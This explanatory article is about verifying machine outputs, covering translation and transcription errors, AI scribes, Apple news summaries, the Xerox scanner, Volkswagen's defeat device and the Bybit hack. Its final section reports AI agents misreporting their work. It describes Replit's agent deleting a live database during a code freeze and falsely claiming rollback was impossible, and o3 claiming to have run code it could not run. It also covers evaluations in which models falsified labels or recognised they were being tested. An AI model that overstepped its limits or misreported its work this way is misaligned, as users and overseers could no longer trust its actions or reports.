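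Android Authority's *I tried Pixel 10's Voice Translate on real calls* (2025) tested the feature between English and Hindi, a pair Google was still offering as a preview, and found the spoken translations decent and usable. But "I'm going to hang up now" became a Hindi sentence about going to hang on something, and in one call the translation used masculine Hindi grammar for the reviewer, who is a woman. A cough, a laugh or a hesitation could make the software skip or misinterpret whole stretches of speech. Skipped speech is probably the bigger danger, since a listener may ask about an odd sentence but has no reason to ask about one they didn't hear.

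A familiar voice may make a wrong word seem more like something the caller said, although the reviewer could easily tell that the voice was artificial.

Google's *Use Voice Translate* explains that the feature is off until the user turns it on, and that both people hear a short announcement in their own language before they start talking. Both should therefore know that the call is translated. But they can't tell from the announcement which sentences are wrong, and the same is true of Free's general warning and of the labels that some laws require on synthetic speech.

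Google also says that the phone stores no audio or transcript and that nobody can retrieve the conversation afterwards. This protects the callers' privacy, but someone who starts to doubt a hotel booking the next day can rely only on memory. The phone shows text on the screen during the call, but the reviewer noticed more errors in it than in the speech. If the two differ, the caller has reason to ask again but can't tell from the text which is right. It is safer to have the hotel confirm the date and price in writing, in its own language if necessary, because the caller can then run the message through a different translation program.

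### A translation on top of the original voice

Apple's Live Translation, a feature of its AirPods earphones, gives the user more to check the translation against. The wearer hears Siri, Apple's assistant, speak the translation while the other person's own voice remains audible, and the text appears in an app on the iPhone. *We tested Apple's Live Translation feature* (Habib) reports a test by the UK consumer organisation Which? in July 2026 with four bilingual speakers, half of it in a quiet room and half with background noise. The translations were generally accurate, but when the Italian speaker mentioned British Airways, the name was translated as "Briti shareway".

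Hearing the original voice helps a listener notice this kind of error. A listener who knows no Italian may still recognise an airline's name when an Italian says it, and can learn the words for "no" and the numbers up to ten before a trip. The listener can also hear whether the speaker is joking or annoyed, which Siri's voice does not convey. But two voices at once are distracting, and Habib found it hard to concentrate on the translation even in the quiet room.

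A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning is harder to catch than nonsense like "Briti shareway". Jewiss (2026), in *I Tested AirPods' Live Translation In Japan*, used the feature for a week in cafés, stations and airports and never ordered the wrong thing. That is encouraging, but a mistake in a coffee order becomes obvious within minutes, while an error in a conversation about an allergy or a rental contract could go unnoticed for much longer. Apple still labels Live Translation a beta, more than a year after launching it.

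The other person may not know that software is translating. The wearer can start Live Translation by pressing the stems of both AirPods, and the translation plays only in the wearer's ears, according to Engadget's *How to use Live Translation with AirPods*. Telling the speaker makes sense, because they can then slow down, avoid idioms and write down any number that matters. This is best done during the conversation, since Apple's app doesn't let users save it for later.

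### Sentences that nobody spoke

Speech recognition can make mistakes even when no translation is involved, and it sometimes adds whole sentences. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, in spring 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. For 187 recordings, or 1.4%, Whisper produced text that matched nothing in the audio.

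One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this roughly, then added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl. When the researchers ran the same recording again a month later, the added text was about dipping sticks in egg wash. Whisper also added a passage about a "terror knife" and several killings after a remark about a boy taking an umbrella. The researchers judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful because the text described violence, included made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a newsreader or an official website.

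They found the invented words by comparing the two runs, since the real words stayed much the same while the invented ones changed. They would have missed any invention that was identical both times, so 1.4% is probably too low for these recordings.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings from other speakers, and long pauses seem to be part of the reason. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains that when a recording contains little or no speech, Whisper writes something that is likely in general. This may be why so much of the invented text resembles the end of an online video, such as "Thank you for watching!"

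By December 2023, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings, so the earlier figures from that year are out of date. Koenecke and colleagues also tried the same recordings on services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. Their evidence for this was weak because they had selected recordings on which Whisper failed, and the other services might have failed on different ones.

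Later work suggests the problem is wider. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven speech recognisers, including three from Nvidia, on recordings of companies' calls with investors. Each recogniser invented text in 21% to 44% of the clips. The researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so these rates don't apply to everyday recordings.

Many of the invented phrases were short, and every recogniser inserted "okay", "yeah" and "thank you". A stray "okay" does no harm in a chat about the weather, but right after "Do you agree to the operation?" it could be read as consent.

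### How often it happens depends on the recording

Zolkepli tested one version of Whisper on 42 recordings of background noise with no speech, and it wrote words for 61.9% of them. It did the same for 97% of music recordings. People download this version about 4.6 million times a month, but many products use other software to remove silence before Whisper processes the audio, so their users should see fewer invented words.

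Zolkepli also searched several collections of recordings for obvious failures, such as words transcribed where a separate program detected no speech. The search found them in 0.05% of clips from parliamentary speeches and 54.7% of YouTube clips with heavy background noise. A general accuracy figure is therefore little help to someone who leaves a recorder running through a coffee break. Any transcript of that break deserves suspicion, while a transcript of dictation in a quiet office is probably fine apart from ordinary mishearings.

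Training a speech recogniser to write nothing when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. One version that other developers trained on sounds without speech wrote words for only 16.7% of the recordings of background noise, but it recovered 41% of the phrases that a voice actually spoke, compared with 70% for the version it was based on. Zolkepli got better results by also training the model on recordings in which a voice does say "thank you for watching" and similar phrases. His best version wrote words for 2.4% of the noise recordings and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases.

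Software that checks finished transcripts for invented text does not yet help much. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tried on Whisper caught 58.5% of the transcripts with invented text, and 53.9% of its warnings were correct. It also needed access to Whisper's inner workings, which ordinary users don't have.

### When the transcript becomes a medical note

Many doctors now use an *AI scribe*, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. The software has to interpret the conversation as well as transcribe it, which adds a second opportunity for error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three such products. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes one of these consultations, a test scenario in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then changed to a wrist brace.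 The note recorded that the splint had been applied. A perfect transcript would not have prevented this mistake, because someone had said "splint".

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at the University of California, Davis checked AI-drafted notes from their own appointments in July and August 2024. Of 356 drafts, 18% left out something the doctor would have included, 11.5% contained invented information, and 9.3% misreported something from the conversation, for example by attributing it to the wrong person. The doctors found that 5.3% of the drafts had an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

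The doctors judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the appointment, so they may not have noticed when a draft left out something they had forgotten too. They were also volunteers, and today's products may be better.

Doctors are supposed to correct the draft before it enters the record. The manufacturer could measure how much doctors changed 960 of the notes, and they left 14.9% of these unchanged. Those doctors weren't necessarily careless, since about two-thirds of the drafts in the quality check needed no correction. But a patient can't tell from a finished note whether the doctor read it closely.

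Tests in Ontario, Canada, were less favourable. Before approving 20 AI scribes for its doctors, the province tried them on two simulated conversations, and its auditor general reviewed the results in 2026. Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients* quotes the finding that all 20 made at least one error. Nine invented information and 17 missed details about mental health, according to Crooks and Liars' *Doctors Are Using AI Notes* (2026). The responsible minister objected that the errors came from tests, not real appointments. That is true but not very reassuring, because about 5,000 doctors in the province use these products. The auditor general said she had asked her own doctor to look at the transcript after her visit.

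Published error rates for AI scribes can look very different partly because researchers count different things. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an experiment by Asgari and colleagues in which 1.47% of 12,999 sentences were invented. This rate is per sentence, so it can't be compared directly with a rate such as 11.5% of notes. If a note has 20 sentences and each has a 1.47% chance of being invented, the chance that the note contains at least one invention is 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%. The real chance would be lower if inventions tend to cluster in the same notes. Patients care about the rate per note, since a single invented allergy can affect their treatment.

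### An interpreter's mistake in the record

Translation and note-taking can also combine. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, staged five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient. A medical student played the interpreter and made 20 scripted errors. The researchers then checked the notes that two AI scribes wrote from the recordings. One scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other carried 12. Three of the cases show how differently this can turn out:

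| What the speaker said | What the interpreter passed on | What the notes said |
|---|---|---|
| Patient: I don't hear that well, and my right ear rings | Only the ringing | One note: "no other hearing problems" |
| Clinician: Have you had black stools or bright red blood? | Only the question about red blood | Both notes: no black stools |
| Clinician: Take two tablets every six hours | Every four hours | Both notes: every six hours |

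In the first two cases, the record contains a denial that the patient never made. In the third, the notes correctly record what the clinician said, and the researchers did not count this as an error that the scribes had carried over. But the patient went home believing that the dose was every four hours, and a clinician reading the note would find nothing wrong. The patient could discover the mistake only by comparing the note, in a language they can read, with what they remember hearing.

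The researchers ran this small, scripted test with human interpreters in August 2025. Translation software would make different mistakes, but a scribe working from its spoken output would have the same problem.

### What disappears with the recording

Koenecke and colleagues could identify the invented sentences because they still had the recordings, which users of some products don't have. Nabla, a company whose medical note-taking tool used Whisper, told the Associated Press that it erased the original audio for data safety. In the same investigation, which Fortune (2024) carried, more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers described invented text in Whisper's transcripts.

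Deleting the recording of a medical appointment protects the patient's privacy, because a thief can't steal a file that no longer exists. But a transcript is a poor substitute for the audio. If the transcript reads "I take it every day" and the patient remembers saying "I don't take it every day", nobody can establish which is right. The transcript can still reveal an error in the summary, such as the thumb splint, but it can't reveal its own errors or preserve the hesitation in a patient's voice. Clinics could reduce the conflict between protecting privacy and checking the record by keeping the audio until the patient has read the note and had a few weeks to object.

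A user who has the recording can avoid listening to all of it by transcribing it again with a different product and playing the places where the two versions disagree. Both versions can still contain the same error, because different recognisers invent some of the same phrases and may mishear the same mumbled word. Numbers, names of medicines, the word "not" and anything next to a long pause are worth playing even where the versions agree.

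Patients without a recording can ask to read the note before they leave, while they and the doctor both remember the conversation.

### A false headline under the BBC's name

In December 2024, iPhones displayed a false alert under the BBC's name that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the US insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Apple's software, not the BBC, had written the alert by condensing several BBC notifications into one short line, using a feature that Apple had just launched in the UK.

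The BBC complained to Apple. It could not correct the alert itself, because a publisher controls only the notifications it sends, and Apple's software writes the summary on the phone. In November, the software had also dropped the word "warrant" when summarizing notifications from the *New York Times*, so the summary read as if Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested. The International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest.

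More errors followed in January 2025. One summary of BBC news claimed that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship before he had played the final. Littler did go on to win, so anyone who looked up the result the next day would have thought the summary was correct. Another summary said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, although the story was about a different player.

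Apple first promised to make clearer which alerts were summaries. In mid-January, about five weeks after the BBC's complaint, it suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining summaries in italics. It brought news summaries back with iOS 26 in September 2025 as an opt-in feature, with a warning that a summary may change a headline's meaning.

This is an improvement, because users who turn the feature on now know that the publisher didn't write the line. They can check whether a line is wrong by tapping the summary to see the separate notifications and opening the article. This takes a few seconds, but many people use summaries to avoid doing it.

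### Whether an error can be a deception

Deceiving people usually means making them believe something false on purpose. Nobody at Apple wanted iPhone owners to think that Mangione had shot himself. Someone who mishears a message and passes it on has made a mistake, and calling that deception loses a useful distinction between carelessness and fraud. On this view, none of the translation, transcription or summary errors above was deceptive.

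Others would judge deception by its effect and by who could have prevented it. Biologists call a harmless fly's wasp-like stripes deceptive without supposing that the fly has a plan. People at Apple chose to have the feature show a model's sentence under a publisher's name. After the BBC complained, they knew what could happen but left the feature running for another month. Even an accurate summary gave some readers the false impression that the BBC had written it.

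Each side seems right about a different part of the case. The false sentence about Mangione was an error, but Apple presented it in a misleading way, which it could have changed without improving the model. The distinction matters to a court or a regulator, but much less to someone reading the alert, because an accidental error and a planted one can have the same wording. In both cases the user has to check the original, for example by opening the article, playing the recording or asking the speaker to write the sentence down.

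A user who suspects an intruder, not just a bad summary, should open the original on another device. Running the software again exposed much of the text that Whisper had made up, but it is a weaker test here because a program that alters text on purpose can make the same change every time.

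## Instruments and screens that show false values

Checking a summary against the original works only if the device presents the original correctly. Investigators have documented three such failures in detail: an office scanner changed digits, a car ran differently during official tests, and a payment website displayed one transaction while its users signed another. None of these required AI, but AI software could cause the same failures, and the checks that exposed them would often still work.

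### A scanner that turned sixes into eights

In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the computer scientist David Kriesel describes how a Xerox office scanner changed numbers on a construction plan in July 2013. The scan labelled one room with an area of about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it with 14. The digits were sharp and neatly printed, so people noticed the mistake only because the areas made no sense.

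In another scan, of a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85. Someone noticed several weeks later because such tables usually list amounts in ascending order and the 85 was out of place. A wrong number that fit the order would probably have gone unnoticed.

The scanner's method of saving space caused the errors. Storing every dot of a scanned page makes a large file, so Xerox's software cut the page into small pieces, often a single character each, and grouped the pieces that looked alike. It saved one piece from each group and reused it wherever the others had been. A page with fifty sixes needed only one picture of a six and a list of fifty positions. But if the software grouped a small 6 with the 8s, a perfect 8 appeared where the 6 had been.

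Most compression damage makes digits blurred or blocky, so the reader knows to be careful, but here the wrong digit was as clear as the right ones. The file format, JBIG2, also allows a safer method that stores the differences between each piece and its substitute, so that the original 6 can be restored. Kriesel concluded that Xerox had left this step out.

To test the scanner, he printed a page of numbers, scanned it, and compared the scan with the original. He used text recognition to find the differences, then checked them by eye because text recognition also makes mistakes. Many sixes had become eights. He put the page online so others could print it and test their machines.

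Scanning a page twice was a less reliable check. One model produced different wrong numbers on each of three runs, which would have made a user suspicious, but another made the same errors every time.

Xerox's support staff were amazed when Kriesel showed them the fault, although the company had warned about substituted characters in its roughly 300-page manuals and in a settings menu. Someone who received a scan by email would have seen neither. The warning was also incomplete. Xerox told customers that the factory settings were safe, but Kriesel reproduced the fault with the recommended compression and a finer resolution than the factory minimum. On August 12, Xerox confirmed a software bug that affected every compression setting. The bug was eight years old and present in hundreds of thousands of machines.

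A day later, Xerox (2013) still called the problem unlikely with normal office documents at the factory settings. It blamed "stress documents", pages that had small or unclear print, had stray dots, or had already been scanned several times. Kriesel replied that the software also changed small characters that were perfectly readable. Neither published an error rate, so we can't easily tell how many wrong numbers went into circulation.

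Xerox vice president Rick Dastin acknowledged in *Update on Scanning Issue* that the company had asked Kriesel to help test its repair. Xerox released the first versions on August 22. The repair could not restore old files, because the software had discarded the original digits. Anyone who had shredded the paper originals could not find out what they said. According to Kriesel, Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archives in March 2015.

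A generative program that sharpens small print could make the same kind of error by replacing a smudged digit with a likely one. In both cases, adding up the numbers can reveal the error. If an invoice lists an item at 85 euros instead of 65, the items will add up to 20 euros more than the printed total, unless the total has changed as well. If a number isn't part of a sum, the user has to check it against the paper original.

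### A car that recognised the emissions test

Kriesel's page of numbers was a good test because the scanner's software handled it like any other page, whereas Volkswagen's software treated tests differently from ordinary driving. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency, covers about 590,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016. Their software detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls on fully only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

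For an official test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The schedule is the same for every car, which makes the tests fair but also easy to recognise. The laboratory's instruments accurately measured how the car ran during the test, but it ran differently the rest of the time.

The discovery began with a small research project at West Virginia University. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put a portable gas analyser in each of three diesel cars, connected it to the exhaust pipe, and drove around California. They called the cars A, B and C in the report, but slides from CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions research centre, give the models. According to the slides, the project had about $69,000 in funding and "serendipity played a major role".

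| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory (limit: 0.043 g/km) | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads |

The high emissions on the road had several possible innocent explanations. A cold engine pollutes more, but the researchers started every road test with a warm one. A broken part could also have been responsible, but the cars' diagnostic systems reported no faults. To check the portable analyser, the researchers connected it to the Passat in the laboratory, next to the official equipment. During the official test, the analyser measured 0.015 g/km and the laboratory equipment measured 0.018. Both readings were low, so the car's higher emissions on the road still needed an explanation.

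Emissions normally differ somewhat between the laboratory and the road. Carder said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a gap of three to four times would not surprise the researchers. The Passat's gap was far larger, with road emissions roughly 13 to 54 times its laboratory result. But the BMW also went well over the limit in the hills, so a high reading on one type of road does not by itself show deception.

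The results also depended on the route. On a trip of almost 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle, the Passat averaged six times the limit, but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. Someone who tested it only on a quiet, level motorway might have concluded that it complied.

The measurements also could not show why the cars polluted more on the road, so federal and Californian regulators investigated further. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the regulators demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015.

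A device that can detect a test can pass it and behave differently afterwards. Kriesel published his test page, so a scanner could be programmed to recognise it. A page of new numbers, scanned in the middle of an ordinary batch, would be a better test. An AI model might also learn to recognise tests from examples, without anyone writing a rule for it. The best precaution is to check the device during ordinary use, with an instrument it doesn't control. For a fridge, leaving a thermometer inside for a normal day is a better check than pressing the "self-test" button.

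### A payment page that displayed a different transaction

On February 21, 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit was moving Ether, a digital currency, from offline storage to an account for daily use. It used a web service called Safe{Wallet}, which required at least three people to sign each transfer. The signers saw a routine transfer on the page and approved it, but the transaction they signed gave thieves control of the storage.

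Bybit said in its first public statement (2025) that the attack had "masked the signing interface" and put the loss at more than $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea five days later. Other estimates of the loss are as low as about $1.4 billion.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain how the page misled the signers. The thieves got into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and changed code that the website sends to every visitor's browser. The site worked as usual for other customers. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the code substituted a different transaction for signing. It then restored the original details, so the next signer also saw the routine transfer.

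This selectiveness resembles Volkswagen's software. Another customer testing the page would have found nothing wrong, and neither would Bybit if it had tried a small transfer from a different account. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the altered code disappeared from the website two minutes after the theft. The forensic company Sygnia could reconstruct it because the signers' browsers had kept copies. At that stage, Sygnia had found no intrusion into Bybit's own systems, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

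CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last and said he had checked the web address. The address was correct because the altered page was on the real website. Requiring three signatures protects against one dishonest employee or one stolen key, but it did not help here because all three signers were reading details from the same altered page.

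Software that looks for unusual payments did not stop the theft either. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Bybit already used an AI system to inspect suspicious withdrawals. In the article, Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point says that a transaction can look normal to such a system when an attacker has gained access by deception.

CertiK points to a similar theft of about $50 million from Radiant Capital in October 2024. The screen also displayed a legitimate transaction while the signing devices received a malicious one, and the signers found nothing wrong in their checks on the page.

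### What a separate signing device could have shown

Each of Bybit's signers had a second screen on a *hardware wallet*, a small device that stores the secret key and makes the digital signature. The altered website could change the page in the browser, but the hardware wallet had to receive the malicious transaction to sign it. Zhou said he did not check the details on his device, made by Ledger. Andrew Fierman, an investigator at the analysis company Chainalysis, told Communications of the ACM that the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on their devices.

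Checking might not have saved them. Rivas and colleagues compared how the two transactions would look on devices that display their contents. The recipient was different, and a code for the type of operation had changed from 0 to 1. But most of the screen was long strings of letters and digits, and the two versions were easy to confuse. The thieves had also made their instruction look like an ordinary transfer. Even the changed code might not have alarmed anyone, because Bybit had made a genuine transaction with the same code in January.

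Some hardware wallets could not have displayed these details, so their owners would have had to approve a transaction they couldn't read, which is called *blind signing*. On a device that did display the details, the most practical check was probably to compare the recipient's address with a copy kept somewhere other than the website. A signer could have done this without understanding the rest of the data. Comparing the address with the one on the web page would also have revealed a mismatch here, but only because the page still showed the genuine recipient.

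The industry has since tried to make these screens readable. Ledger's *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) announced an open standard in May 2026 for describing transactions in plain language. Bruikman concedes that the information on separate devices is often accurate but hard to interpret without technical knowledge. *Clear Signing* says that under the standard, a developer publishes a description of what each instruction does, and the user's device displays it on its own screen.

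Users must also trust the description, which comes from outside the transaction and could be wrong. Independent reviewers are supposed to check the descriptions, and each wallet decides which sources to accept. In a case like Bybit's, a wallet would probably have found no approved description for the thieves' instruction. That would be a useful warning, unless users see it so often with harmless transactions that they learn to ignore it.

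Bank customers can also use a separate display. Suppose Bob enters a payment on his laptop and approves it in his bank's phone app. If malicious software on the laptop has changed the account number, the phone can show him the number the bank received. He should compare that number with the invoice, not with the laptop screen, which the intruder may control. The phone is a separate check only if he entered the payment on another device.

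Bob also can't use a second screen to check whether he started with the right account number. If software changed Alice's number during their phone call, the laptop, the bank and the phone will all have the thief's number.

An AI assistant that shops for its user raises the same problem. If the assistant writes the message "Buy this charger for 20 euros?" and also fills in the order, the user must rely on the assistant to describe the order accurately. The shop's own checkout page or the bank's approval screen is a more reliable place to check it. AI agents can also misreport work they have already done, and a separate approval screen does not help users detect that.

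### How far apart two instruments can be

The researchers in West Virginia could trust their road measurements partly because they had compared two instruments on the same car. People can also compare two instruments at home, but they need to know how much difference to expect between the readings.

Suppose the app for a medicine fridge shows 4.0 °C and a separate thermometer inside shows 5.3 °C. The fridge's manufacturer states an error of up to 1 °C in either direction, and the thermometer's manufacturer states 0.5 °C. If the fridge is really at 5 °C, the app could show as little as 4 °C and the thermometer as much as 5.5 °C. The two readings can therefore differ by up to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 °C with nothing wrong, and the 1.3 °C gap is within that limit. If the thermometer showed 11 °C, the 7 °C gap would be too large to result from the stated errors.

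Adding the two errors is a cautious rule, because both instruments will rarely be at their limits in opposite directions. If the errors are independent, a closer estimate comes from adding their squares and taking the square root:

√(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.1 °C

If each stated error covers about 95% of instruments and follows a bell curve, a gap above 1.1 °C would occur by chance in about one pair in twenty. The 1.3 °C gap is therefore worth checking further, but it doesn't justify accusing the manufacturer. Repeating the comparison every day won't explain the gap, because a thermometer that reads slightly high today will probably read high tomorrow too.

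Stated errors can also be misleading. The data sheet for the portable analyser in the Volkswagen tests gives an accuracy of 2.5% "of full scale", not of the reading. For nitrogen oxides, the full scale was 1,600 parts per million, so the error could be 40 parts per million at any reading. That is 4% of a reading of 1,000 but 80% of a reading of 50. Anyone comparing two instruments at the low end of their range should first convert the percentage into actual units.

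For the same reason, the side-by-side test with the Passat was more informative than the data sheet. The two instruments differed by 0.003 g/km. On the road, the low end of the Passat's range was five times the limit and about 0.2 g/km above the laboratory result, a gap more than sixty times as large as the difference between the instruments.

The two instruments must measure the same thing at the same time. A thermometer in a fridge door is normally warmer than a sensor at the back, so it should sit next to the sensor for about half an hour before the user compares the readings. The instruments also need separate sensors. Two fitness apps that get their heart rate data from the same wristband will agree even if the wristband is wrong.

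A large gap between the readings doesn't show which instrument is wrong. The user can check the thermometer in a glass of crushed ice and water, which should be very close to 0 °C. As with Kriesel's page of numbers, the user knows the right answer in advance. If the thermometer reads correctly, the problem is more likely to be in the fridge or its app.

A mismatch between the thermometer and the app could still be an ordinary fault, since a failing sensor can send a wrong value that the software passes on unaltered. If the fridge has its own display, and the display agrees with the thermometer but the app does not, something has changed or delayed the number on its way to the phone. The user can also open the door for a few minutes, which will raise the thermometer reading. If the app stays at exactly 4.0 °C, it may be showing an old reading, although some apps update only every 15 minutes.

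Comparing instruments cannot rule out a small change to the readings. If software subtracted 1 °C from every reading, the difference between the instruments would often stay within the 1.5 °C allowed for their errors. That could matter for a medicine that has to stay below 8 °C, because a fridge at 8.5 °C would appear to be at 7.5 °C. A better thermometer, with an error of 0.1 °C, would reduce the allowance only to 1.1 °C, since the fridge's own error remains. When the temperature is this close to the limit, it is safer to go by the better thermometer and set the fridge to a colder temperature.

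## AI agents that report work they did not do

A personal AI agent can cancel a subscription, pay a bill or answer an email, and then tell the user what it did. OpenAI launched such agents, called Dots, in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model that powered them at launch, describes them as always-on agents meant to handle everything. Meta offers a similar agent called Muse. Bybit's signers had a second screen where they could check a transaction before approving it, but someone who hands a task to an agent often learns about the result only afterwards, from the agent.

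### One model does the work and writes the report

Suppose Bob asks his agent to cancel his gym membership. The agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that runs its commands. The model writes a command, such as one to open the gym's website, and the software returns the result as text. The model uses that result to write the next command. After perhaps twenty steps, it writes Bob a message instead of a command: "I've cancelled your membership."

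The model produces this sentence the same way it produces the commands, as text that fits what came before. Unless the developer has added a separate check, nothing compares the sentence with what the gym's website returned. The agent can report a cancellation even if the last page was an error message, and Bob has seen none of the steps. If the agent also manages his email and the gym writes that the request failed, Bob may learn this only from a line in the agent's next summary, or not at all.

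OpenAI tests its models for false statements about four things, which could look like this in Bob's case:

| False statement about | What the agent writes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A completed action | "I've cancelled your membership" | The website returned an error |
| Access to a tool | "I looked it up on the gym's website" | The website never opened |
| Verification | "I checked that there's no final fee" | The agent didn't look for one |
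| Work in the background | "I'm still waiting for their reply" | Nothing is running |

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

The best-known case comes from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted the app's live database, although he had ordered a freeze on all changes. The lost data included records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to *Oopsie Replit AI deletes massive amounts of code and data* in the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs.

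Lemkin then asked about restoring an earlier version. According to his posts, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI goes rogue* (2025), the agent said this was impossible and that it had destroyed all earlier versions. In fact, the restoration worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that he also said the company had backups. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) lists the company's remedies: separate databases for development and live use, better restoration, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. These make a deletion less likely and easier to reverse, but they would not stop an agent from wrongly telling a user that the data is gone for good.

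The agent also invented records. Leo's Lightbulbs reports about 4,000 fake user accounts and describes them as an attempt to hide the damage. That explanation is doubtful for at least some of the invented data, because Lemkin was complaining about made-up data before the deletion, according to the day-by-day account in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

Many reports quoted the agent's admission that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment". The admission may not be a reliable explanation, because it came from the same model that had just been wrong about the backups. Lemkin had earlier made the agent write an apology email, and he found lies or half-truths in that too.

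### Code that o3 could not have run

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had found the same kind of false report in April 2025. It tested a pre-release version of o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, without giving it a tool for running code. The model still claimed to have run programs for the user, and in one conversation it said it had done so on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When a user pointed out that a number the model claimed to have tested was not actually prime, the model blamed a copying mistake.

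The conversations with o3 are still instructive because o3 answered each challenge with another plausible detail, though its error rate no longer matters much now that newer models have replaced it. We tend to believe a specific story because a person who describes the laptop they used has probably used one, but a language model can supply such details with no extra effort.

### What developers measured in 2026

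For the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI chose coding tasks that were likely to elicit dishonest reports and counted how often a model's final message contained one. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, introduced in July as OpenAI's flagship in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a simpler test, OpenAI gave the models a task that needed a web search while the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

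These ratios show progress, but Bob can't tell from them how often to expect a false report. Four times as often could mean 40% against 10%, or 0.4% against 0.1%. OpenAI tested the models without the standard instructions it uses in its own products to discourage such behaviour, so Bob's agent should do better than the same model did in the tests.

A replay of real work gives a better idea of ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last turn, given the conversation up to that point. An automatic monitor for misconduct flagged minor problems in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's. Overstated success is a typical minor problem, but the figures also include others, such as ignored instructions, so the rate of false reports alone must be lower. The replay also covered only coding, which is quite different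 from an errand such as cancelling a gym membership.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra label data in a simulated research project. Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated a false claim to a human or withheld a correction, so asking again would not always have helped. Apollo does not treat Astra's low rate as strong evidence of honesty, partly because the model often recognised that it was being tested.

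### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

The improvement did not carry over to the next model. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model had shown more deception than its predecessor. It sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission.

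Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less "lazy" but had fallen short in "how it communicates back to the user" (LBC, *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns*). In a Wall Street Journal interview, she described a trade-off between staying within the user's instructions and persisting when a task gets difficult (Mint, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*). Users want an agent to try a second route when a gym's website fails, and to tell them if that fails too.

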